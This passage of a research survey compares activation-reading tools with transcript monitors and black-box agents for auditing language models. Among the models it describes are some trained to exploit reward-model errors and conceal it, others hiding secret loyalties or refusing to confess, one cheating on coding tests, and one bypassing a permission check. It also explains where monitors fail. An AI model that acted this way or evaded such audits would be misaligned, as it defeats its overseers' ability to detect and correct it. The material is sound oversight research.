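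We would expect a tie, because the text reader is a copy of the target and computes nearly the same activations as it reads the transcript. The oracle still has more layers with which to process them. An activation from halfway through the target enters the oracle after its second layer, so almost the whole oracle can process it, whereas the text reader has only half its layers left after computing its own version. If the two do tie, the extra layers help little on questions of this kind.

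If the tie held on every task, a developer with the transcript could monitor a model by fine-tuning a copy of it as a text reader, without saving activations or passing them to a second model. The footnote doesn't show whether a text reader would also be enough for people outside the company, who may have to read the transcript with a different model that computes different activations.

A tie would matter less for interpretability, where a researcher may only want to know what one activation contains. Oracles would also still be useful for fine-tuned targets such as the Taboo models, because a copy of the original model cannot compute their activations.

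Some researchers defend reading activations because a model can falsify text more easily. The forum post *eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with nlas* offers a weak intuition for this view, that a model can rarely take an action without representing it internally, even if its transcript never mentions it. Another post, *I sort of think of activation oracles as “chain of thought monitoring, but for activations”*, acknowledges that simple black-box methods mostly do better than oracles in auditing tests, and that the case for oracles currently rests on conceptual arguments. The experiments above don't test this defence, because Qwen had no reason to disguise its reasoning. The argument also applies in part to the trained text reader. If the target represents its real aim while writing a misleading transcript, a copy of the target that reads the transcript may well represent the same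 aim, and fine-tuning might teach the copy to report that aim.

### When the working gives the behaviour away

One experiment comes close to the control in the footnote, though it uses a probe instead of an oracle. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained a text monitor and an activation probe on the same labels. Both had to detect whether a hint in the prompt had changed the answer given by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned to reason in writing and rely on hints. The hint was always correct, so neither method could succeed by checking whether the answer was right.

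The text monitor reached an AUC of 0.89 on mathematics problems from a dataset that neither method had trained on, and the probe, which read the activations at the answer, reached 0.91. On a new set of everyday questions, the text monitor reached 0.64 and the probe 0.76. When Ferreira and colleagues gave both methods the reasoning without the answer, the text monitor mostly beat the probe on mathematics, while the probe kept some advantage on question answering.

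The researchers attribute the difference to how the hint affects the written reasoning. In mathematics, the model's answer contradicted its own last calculation in 79 percent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4 percent of the others. In question answering, the comparable sign was that the reasoning did not mention the chosen option, which happened in 26 percent of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 7 percent of the others. To test the explanation, the researchers created a mismatch by replacing the reasoning with that from a random other question whenever the hint had changed the answer. The text monitor's average AUC on question answering rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

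This evidence suggests that activations add most when a model can write plausible reasoning for an answer it took from elsewhere. But the model was very small and the researchers had trained it to rely on hints, so larger models might show more or fewer signs of this in their reasoning.

Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be especially valuable for models that reason without writing anything down. Ferreira and colleagues tested two such models, which pass vectors from step to step instead of words and show only the final answer. Even without written reasoning, activation probes didn't always beat text monitors. On new mathematics problems, the probes scored higher with both models (0.87 to 0.81 and 0.85 to 0.78). On new everyday questions, the probe scored higher with the first model (0.74 to 0.64) but lower with the second (0.53 to 0.62).

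### How well text monitors do on hard tasks

Ivanova and colleagues looked for reasoning tasks on which reading the chain of thought is not enough. They collected nine, mostly about Qwen3-32B, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the text monitor, giving it a description of the task and sometimes a few examples. They compared it with probes on activations and a simple classifier that uses only how often each word occurs. They tested every method both on material like its training data and on different material.

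For yes/no tasks, the score is the share of positive cases a method gets right multiplied by the share of negative cases it gets right. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and always giving the same answer scores 0. For estimating how uncertain Qwen's answer is partway through its reasoning, the score is $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Task | Test material | GPT-5.2 reading the text | Best probe |
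|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model deferring to the user? | Familiar | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Did it copy a professor's hint? | Familiar | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Did it copy a professor's hint? | Unfamiliar | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| How undecided is it? ($R^2$) | Familiar | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| How undecided is it? ($R^2$) | Unfamiliar | −1.64 | −0.88 |

The first row is relevant to the March sycophancy test, which used the same collection of moral dilemmas. Jakkli and colleagues had listed sycophancy among the tasks where text inversion cannot help, because the reasoning never mentions the user's opinion. Yet with a few examples, GPT-5.2 recognised sycophantic reasoning from the text as well as a probe did from activations. This may be partly because Qwen's reasoning shows more uncertainty on the questions where it defers to the user. On unfamiliar material, a sarcasm detection test, a measure of that uncertainty alone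 reached an AUC of 0.83, while both GPT-5.2 and the probes fell to chance by the main score.

The text monitor did worst at predicting whether Qwen would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 continuations from each point and kept only the points where at least 45 agreed, so the label does not depend on a single sample. Only half of the test cases were positive, but GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to nearly all the cases when asked for a yes-or-no answer. When it gave a confidence score instead, its AUC was 0.60 to 0.62 on familiar material, while every probe exceeded 0.90 even when trained on other subjects.

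The word-frequency classifier, which has no access to activations, also far outperformed GPT-5.2 on this task, so a gap of that size is not strong evidence for reading activations. The signal was in the text, but the monitor had not learned to use it, while the classifier and the probes had trained on 46,160 labelled examples. Similarly, on unfamiliar material across the seven main tasks, word frequencies and one kind of probe both scored significantly above chance, and the monitors generally lagged behind. Much of the monitors' deficit therefore seems to come from a lack of training. The team also added to the deficit by choosing tasks on which GPT-5.2 falls short, and it reports that text monitors already do well on most realistic tasks.

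Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle trained on these tasks could usually match a linear probe but never significantly beat one. In a later version of the testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, human reviewers and frontier text monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. The best method varied by task, and a combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks.

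## Auditing agents with and without activation tools

The comparisons so far looked for something chosen in advance, such as a hidden word or signs of deference to the user. The auditor of a new model doesn't know what to look for. To imitate this situation in an auditing game, researchers implant a fault in a model, and an auditor who doesn't know what it is investigates and reports what seems wrong. Unlike in the single-guess tests on secret-keeping models, the auditor can hold long conversations with the model and follow up on anything odd.

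Human auditors vary widely in skill and can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) replaced them with agents, language models that choose their own next step and can call tools. Many agents can start from the same state, so researchers can measure a tool's uplift as how much more often agents identify the fault with the tool than when they can only chat with the target. Chatting with the target is already a form of black-box elicitation, but an activation tool also adds computation and often a second language model that puts the findings into words. To show that the activations themselves made the difference, researchers need to compare the tool with a black-box tool that has similar computation and language-model help.

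Extra compute alone can greatly improve auditing results. Anthropic's first investigator agent won its auditing game in 13 percent of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

### A model that exploits its graders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game in May 2026 to test natural language autoencoders. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers deliberately misaligned in 2025. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 errors supposedly common to all reward models (the models that score responses during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes because, according to the fictional study, reward models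 give such recipes higher scores.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the target's training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the autoencoder on generic text that did not include the fictional study. To succeed, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew its odd habits were documented errors of reward models.

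In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to training data succeeded between 12 and 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the target to show a quirk, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

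The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contains the documents about the fictional study, and these agents did better than those with access to everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that agents expect misalignment to come from later training, so they mostly search that data if they have it. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. A better-directed search was therefore enough to remove the NLA's uplift.

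None of the conditions that the researchers discuss replaces the NLA with an equal amount of black-box effort. One could add a tool that makes the target write the user's next message, a technique that researchers had already used on this model in 2025. One could also run more agents. If an agent without an NLA wins 3 percent of the time, and runs are independent, the number of runs $k$ needed to match a single run at 13 percent satisfies

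$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^k = 0.13$$

which gives $k \approx 4.6$. Five runs would be enough, provided that the auditor could recognise the one correct report. The real success rate is below 3 percent, so the number could be much larger. However, an NLA is expensive too, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads.

The definition of a win also affects the comparison. The researchers found that an earlier grader undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to credit it. That is reasonable, but an agent can now win by citing an NLA description that names the phenomenon, while an agent that infers the motive from behaviour alone may lose because it can't show that the target knows about the errors. The NLA helped agents connect quirks to a cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

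Some of that contribution may come from what the NLA's verbalizer had learned before it read any activations. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about the fictional study. The verbalizer could recognise chocolate in a recipe and supply the rest from that earlier training, much as the reader in the reverse PersonaQA test supplied traits that its target had never learned. The sparse autoencoder did not start with this information, and it found features for individual quirks but none for reward-model bias.

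For an auditor, this matters less than it did with PersonaQA, because the verbalizer's knowledge comes from the target's own training. The researchers describe NLA training as drawing out the target's latent knowledge. But a copy of the target given the same training on text instead of activations might reveal the study just as well, and they report no such control. One result suggests that the activations do contribute, which is that NLAs for a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific quirks but not reward models. If the explanations came only from the verbalizer's memory, the choice of layer should have made little difference.

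That result also depended heavily on earlier work. The team chose a layer just before the midpoint because previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Its NLAs for other Claude models read the layer two thirds of the way through, and an auditor using that depth would probably have missed the root cause.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has the original model as well as the fine-tuned one can look at what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, from October 2025, describes a method that runs both models on the same $N = 10{,}000$ ordinary web texts and averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions $j$:

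$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right)$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what fine-tuning adds everywhere. The method reads $\bar{\delta}_j$ with Patchscopes and the logit lens. It also adds an enlarged copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 ordinary prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats wrote about cat coffee.

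*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* then tests whether these results help a GPT-5 agent work out what 33 model organisms were trained on. Each extra prompt goes to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The black-box agents also see normal answers to the same 20 prompts. A grader scores each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 generally means the agent got the broad subject right.

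| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The black-box agent did worse than the better of the two agents with activation differences, despite having ten times as many extra prompts, so more questions of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. However, the prompts were ordinary messages, and the comparison does not include an agent that could write the opening of the target's reply or give it a raw document to continue. Even with ordinary messages, the black-box agents did very well on the Taboo models, because those models openly say that they are playing a guessing game.

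The researchers present the large gap as a warning about the model organisms. They retrained some of the models that had learned false facts, using equal amounts of narrow and unrelated data, and no agent then averaged above 2.

Karvonen and colleagues used a similar mixture in their test of activation oracles. They trained six models, based on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, to give risky financial advice, give bad medical advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. They replaced the earlier reading methods with an oracle and gave it the activation differences on the first ten tokens of the request for a barista joke. They asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" and gave the agent ten of its answers.

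The oracle and the earlier difference method both scored about 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, slightly above the black-box agents. A 2 means the agent named the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. The oracle was more practical because it needed no tuning for each model, while the earlier method used about 100 trial responses to find the right strength for the added vector.

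Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the agents could have scored above 2, because most of these models behaved normally outside the subject they were trained on. Only one of the six, a Qwen model trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers to general questions at a significant rate (18 percent). But the models still gave bad advice within their subject. An agent that had learned from the oracle that the subject was finance could have asked how to invest savings and seen the problem in the reply, which would have earned at least a 3. Yet longer interactions did not improve the agent's score. The agents may therefore have had a useful clue but failed to follow it up.

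### Fifty-six models and twelve tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested activation tools against much stronger black-box tools. They taught 14 behaviours to Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. Some models learned from demonstrations in chat transcripts, and others from 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess. One method trained the model to imitate answers from which a language model had removed the confession. The other, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. According to Anthropic, the models trained on documents initially confessed on more than half of the test prompts, and KTO brought the rate below 2 percent for both kinds of model.

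The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten predictions. A run succeeded if at least one prediction was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

Three black-box tools let the agent write the opening of the target's reply, have the target write the user's next message, or give the target raw text to continue. On their own, they made almost no difference, with success rates between 34.5 and 35.0 percent. In later versions of the tools, a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Success rose to 51.6 percent for reply openings, 53.2 percent for user messages and 58.0 percent for raw text. These versions had the same kind of access to the target, so the gain of 17 to 23 points came entirely from using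 that access better.

The five white-box tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The steering tools add a vector to the target's activations and show the agent how the target's answer changes. Whether the five tools helped depended on how the target had been trained.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | White-box tools, average change from chat alone | Best black-box tools |
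|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% with raw text |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% with raw text |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | Within 1 point | Modest gains |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

On the easiest models, in the first row, the white-box average rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. That average includes steering towards honesty, which scored 11 points below chat alone because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The other four tools average about 51 percent. Logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little, so most of the gain must have come from activation oracles and the other kind of steering. Those two methods each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

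An auditor who compared the oracles only with chat could therefore have concluded that reading activations works on these models. The same oracles would have a negative uplift if the baseline were the raw-text tool. That tool has an advantage on these models, because a model trained on documents about itself will readily continue such a document. On models trained on demonstrations and with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and no tool of either kind helped much.

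Effort was unequal in this study too. The agent could give the improved black-box tools a hint about what to try, while the three activation readers worked from 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour appears only in a particular context, generic prompts may never bring it into the activations. The 25,000-token limit also did not apply to anything the tools wrote, including the inputs the second model composed.

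Ordinary conversation was enough for the agent to identify flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because the models display these in almost any reply. On one model trained on documents to oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either reply openings or raw text. The difference between 14 and 15 is too small to matter. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so all of these scores may be somewhat inflated.

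Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the target write user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the target treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations.

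A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders picked out features for competitive programming in its activations, but the agents then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it affects black-box tools as well. Agents that could give the target raw text never did so in two thirds of their runs. Agents that received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries. But they found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because they relied on the summaries and explored less. A low score for an activation reader in such a test can therefore depend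 on how the agent used it as much as on what it found.

### How the fault was trained

The four kinds of model in *AuditBench* may also differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, which could make some easier to audit than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models (about a billion parameters each) to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when discussing the military. For each quirk, they adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it at a similar rate on relevant prompts.

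The researchers used seven training methods. Six add the quirk to a finished model, using demonstrations, documents or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh puts the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour might arise. The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model of a different family learns from a teacher's answers. They then gave an activation oracle the differences between each model and its original on prompts unrelated to the quirk. Another language model had to identify the quirk from the oracle's answers.

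| Model | Average success with the oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk in the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Across all students of trained teachers, the oracle's success rate averaged 16.3 percent, so distillation made the quirks about two and a half times harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on the activations. A student learns only from its teacher's normal writing, so it may not pick up that mark.

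The more realistic training scored low, but no other training method was consistently easy or hard to read. The ranking depended on the quirk, the reading method and sometimes the original model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so chance in training does not explain most of the variation.

Mixing in unrelated data, the usual remedy for narrow training, did not consistently lower the oracle's success. In eight comparisons on one family of models, adding an equal amount of such data lowered it substantially twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. The mixed data that Karvonen and colleagues used therefore doesn't guarantee that their models were a hard test.

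Szablewski and colleagues measured how easily activation readers find a quirk, but did not compare them with a black-box agent that asks its own questions. In their black-box check, a language model read responses to prompts that avoid the quirk's subject and usually found almost nothing. An agent that asked for dinner suggestions could have noticed a quirk such as the preference for Italian food. Versions of the model trained by different methods show this preference at similar rates, so such an agent should do about equally well on all of them. The oracle's success varies widely across these versions, so whether it beats the agent could depend on the training method alone.

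A tool's ranking in auditing games is a weak guide to how well it will work on other models. In a separate test of predicting a model's behaviour, Anthropic found that none of three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games worked better than reading the transcript alone.

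## Predicting how a changed prompt changes behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation tools on odd behaviour that ordinary models show without special training. In auditing games, by contrast, researchers plant the faults in the target models.

Nobody planted these behaviours, so there is no list of true causes to check an explanation against. But a good explanation should still help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if a model misreads some code because the parameter names are misleading, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake. Earlier tests of this kind mostly involved planting a hint in the prompt and then removing it, so they covered only one kind of cause.

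### From an odd reply to a testable claim

Karvonen and colleagues built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It starts with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 replies to each from the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for checking whether a single reply shows the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.

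An agent then looks for the cause by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and sampling 30 new replies each time. Another model answers the fixed question for every reply, to measure how often the behaviour occurs before and after each edit. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline keeps only high-scoring investigations.

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its "max" parameter, rounds down, and adds its "min" parameter. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma treated max as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

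Other edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma still made the error 57 percent of the time. When the agent removed everything from the script except the function, the rate was 93 percent, so the surrounding code was not the cause.

The agent's explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only on the measured outcomes. Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims, each stating that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they leave out edits with results in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent considered each of those edits worth trying.

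The gap between 15 and 50 is there because a rate measured on 30 replies is noisy. If a behaviour really occurs half the time both before and after an edit, the standard error of the measured change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

A change of 50 points is almost four times that, so chance alone would rarely produce a true claim.

The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once, and edits whose effect did not recur when another agent made the same edit from a description. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B. Of the Gemma claims, 682 are true, so a predictor that always answered "true" would be right 53 percent of the time.

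### The transcript with and without activations

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and one claim, then gives the probability that the claim is true. The claim includes the behaviour's original rate. In the baseline condition, the predictor sees only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it can also call one activation tool up to five times. With an activation oracle, it chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about it. With an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returns a description of each activation, and the sparse autoencoder returns the 15 most active features.

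Every predictor has the transcript, as the auditors of the secret-keeping models did, so any uplift has to come from what the activations add to the transcript.

None of the tools gave any uplift. The table gives the AUC on the Gemma claims for Opus and two other predictors the researchers tried as a check.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
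| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

In all nine combinations of predictor and tool, the predictor scored lower than it did with the transcript alone. For Opus and GPT-5.5, the differences were at most 0.01, too small to show that the tools made predictions worse. Gemini clearly did worse with the NLA and the sparse autoencoder. On Qwen3-8B, Opus scored about 0.81 from the transcript, and no tool raised its score.

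Accuracy on the Gemma claims shows a change that barely appears in the AUC. The figures below for the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder are calculated from how many of Opus's answers each tool changed and in which direction. The last column could be off by about a point because the published shares are rounded.

| Information available to Opus | True claims | False claims | All claims |
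|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 73% | 74% | 73.5% |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 69% | 76% | 72.6% |
| Transcript and NLA | 63% | 81% | 71.5% |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 66% | 77% | 71.5% |

With any of the tools, Opus more often predicted that an edit would make no difference. This improved its predictions on the false claims but worsened them on the true ones. The AUC depends only on how the claims rank against one another, so a general drop in the probabilities barely affects it.

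Karvonen and colleagues tested whether other settings would make the tools more useful, allowing 2 or 10 calls instead of 5, and 16 or 64 tokens per call instead of 32. The change in AUC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95 percent interval included zero. (At the main settings, the NLA's deficit was 0.012 in these checks, though the scores in the first table imply 0.006.) On short transcripts, they also gave Opus the NLA's description of every token, so that it could not miss the important ones, but this did not help either.

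They also rewrote the instructions by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They trained activation oracles for Qwen3-8B on additional data. Using all 4,433 Gemma claims, without quality filters, did not change the result.

These checks make it unlikely that the researchers used the tools badly, but the true uplift may not be exactly zero. With this many claims, a single AUC near 0.81 has a standard error of about 0.012. The standard error of the difference between two predictors' AUCs should be somewhat smaller because both are scored on the same claims. The test would have detected an uplift of 0.05 but could have missed one of 0.01.

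### Why the extra evidence did not help

The tools changed Opus's answer on 8 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. To see why these changes didn't improve the score, Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's descriptions for 952 of the Gemma claims.

A claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The descriptions almost always mentioned both, but the transcript usually showed both already. Opus lacked the link between them, and a language model acting as judge found that link stated explicitly in the descriptions for only 3 of the 479 true claims (0.6 percent). The figure rose only to 1.2 percent when the judge read the descriptions of every token in the transcript, so poor choice of tokens was not the reason.

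Weaker clues were more common. A second judge, blind to which claims were true, found that the descriptions gave some support to the proposed link for 47 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. The frequency of these clues predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, while Opus reached 0.77 on the same claims by reading the transcripts. Adding the clues to Opus's predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001, so the transcripts already contained nearly all the useful information in the clues.

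With so few direct statements, Opus had to draw conclusions from what the descriptions left out, which worked only in some cases. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required the chatbot to answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so Opus concluded that the added requirement would have no effect and correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25.

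In another example, Gemma had to write an introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this. The NLA's description of the activation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme. Opus again took the lack of a clue to mean that the edit would not matter and lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20, but this time the edit did matter.

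This habit may explain much of the shift towards "no effect". An NLA's training doesn't require it to mention the word that caused a behaviour. If it doesn't mention a word, that is only weak evidence that the word had no effect, but a predictor may treat it as stronger evidence than it is.

The descriptions themselves can also mislead. Gemma once looked up a Twitch channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", after copying the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions at that point were about naming famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus had at first correctly suspected the default setting, but the descriptions led it to drop that explanation.

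### How much the activations could contain

The tools may have failed because the activations hold little of the needed information. Anyone with the weights can run the edited prompt and come close to settling whether a claim is true, but the activations record only a single run on the original prompt. When Gemma reads "max" and "min", its activations may show that it interprets them as the limits of a range. Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described Gemma as generating a random integer "between min and max", and this helped the predictor. But the activations need not show how Gemma would have interpreted "a" and "b", because it never processed them.

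Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also suggest that activations may carry little information about counterfactuals. They cite the CHIVE result and their own finding that better NLAs were no better at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues leave open two other explanations: the link may be in the activations but current tools fail to extract it, or finding it may require studying the model's weights or circuits. A probe trained on CHIVE claims would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include one.

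The researchers also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and did the same with claims about Llama. If a model could use private information about itself, it should have beaten the other model at predicting its own behaviour, but neither did. All four trained models came close to or matched Opus reading the transcript.

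A later study found a large advantage for self-prediction on other questions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, called the observer. Across five tests of misbehaviour such as flattery and lying, the observer's average AUC was 0.907, while two outside models trained on the same data averaged 0.684 and 0.647. In one counterfactual test, the models predict, for example, whether mentioning a bet with a charity at stake would raise or lower a numerical estimate. The observer scored 0.890 on this test, and the outside models scored around 0.7 or lower.

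These gaps probably overstate the value of sharing weights with the target. The two trained models were weak baselines, since GLM-5.3, an outside model without this training, averaged 0.828 from the transcripts alone. The observer also processes the transcript with the target's own weights, as a text reader made from a copy of the target would, so it is not an activation reader in the sense used here. Its success suggests that a model can have usable information about its own behaviour, but not that an NLA or an oracle could extract that information from saved activations.

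Nobody knows how high a predictor could score on the CHIVE claims, because some edits may have effects that no one could foresee without trying them. An AUC of 0.81 from the transcript may therefore leave less room for improvement than it seems. There was some room, since the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.015 higher than Opus on the unfiltered claims. The researchers also repeated the tool comparison on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, where the transcript-only score was 0.87. No tool helped, even on the claims where Opus's predictions were uncertain and the transcript-only score fell to 0.78.

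All three predictors were also very capable models, and a weaker one might gain from the tools. When Karvonen and colleagues trained target models to explain their own behaviour in words, the explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. Helping a weak predictor would matter little in practice if the auditor could use a stronger one.

### Why the same tools can find planted secrets

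The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games. The two results are compatible because the tasks require different information. Narrow fine-tuning adds a concept to a Taboo model's activations, such as gold, that appears nowhere in the prompt. That concept is the answer, so the auditor does not need to know how it affects the model's behaviour.

In the randomNum example, the cause is visible in the prompt, but so are dozens of other features that might have caused the error. Activations on "max" and "min" would represent those words whether or not they led to the error. Looking for an unexpected concept therefore doesn't help, because the candidates are all familiar features. Choosing between them requires evidence that links a particular feature to the error, which the NLA's descriptions almost never contained.

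The tools could read activations but not change them. Changing an activation and observing the effect would have been close to running the edited prompt, and the predictor's task is to guess the result of that run. For the same reason, the predictor could not question the target model. The null result therefore does not apply to steering or other interventions, and it does not show whether reading activations is better or worse than black-box elicitation.

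Anyone who can run the target model can find the answer by trying the edit, so an auditor would never need a tool for these questions. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, discusses this in a comment on the team's forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He considers the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but he doesn't consider it a test of the strongest case for them, which concerns questions that are hard to settle by experiment. For example, a model may avoid harming someone because it treats the situation as a test. Checking this with edited prompts requires a scenario that offers a chance to do serious harm and still looks real, which is very difficult to write.

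If a tool fails on questions whose answers can be checked, that is still a reason to doubt it on questions whose answers can't. Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, to support claims such as that a model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it regarded doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. Most case studies in system cards also don't compare the tool's findings with those of someone who read only the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the activations contributed.

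A tool that cannot confirm a cause might still suggest one that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues compared this use with plain guessing on four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour in a Claude model. In one, Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English without translating the replies. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which were both trained before the cases were published. They asked for five guesses at the cause, ten times per case.

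For each behaviour and each model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. The guessers had no activations, so an NLA was not necessary to think of these causes. However, there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. The comparison also starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed, so it does not cover the use of NLAs to search many transcripts for unnoticed behaviour.

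## Facts a model registers but does not report

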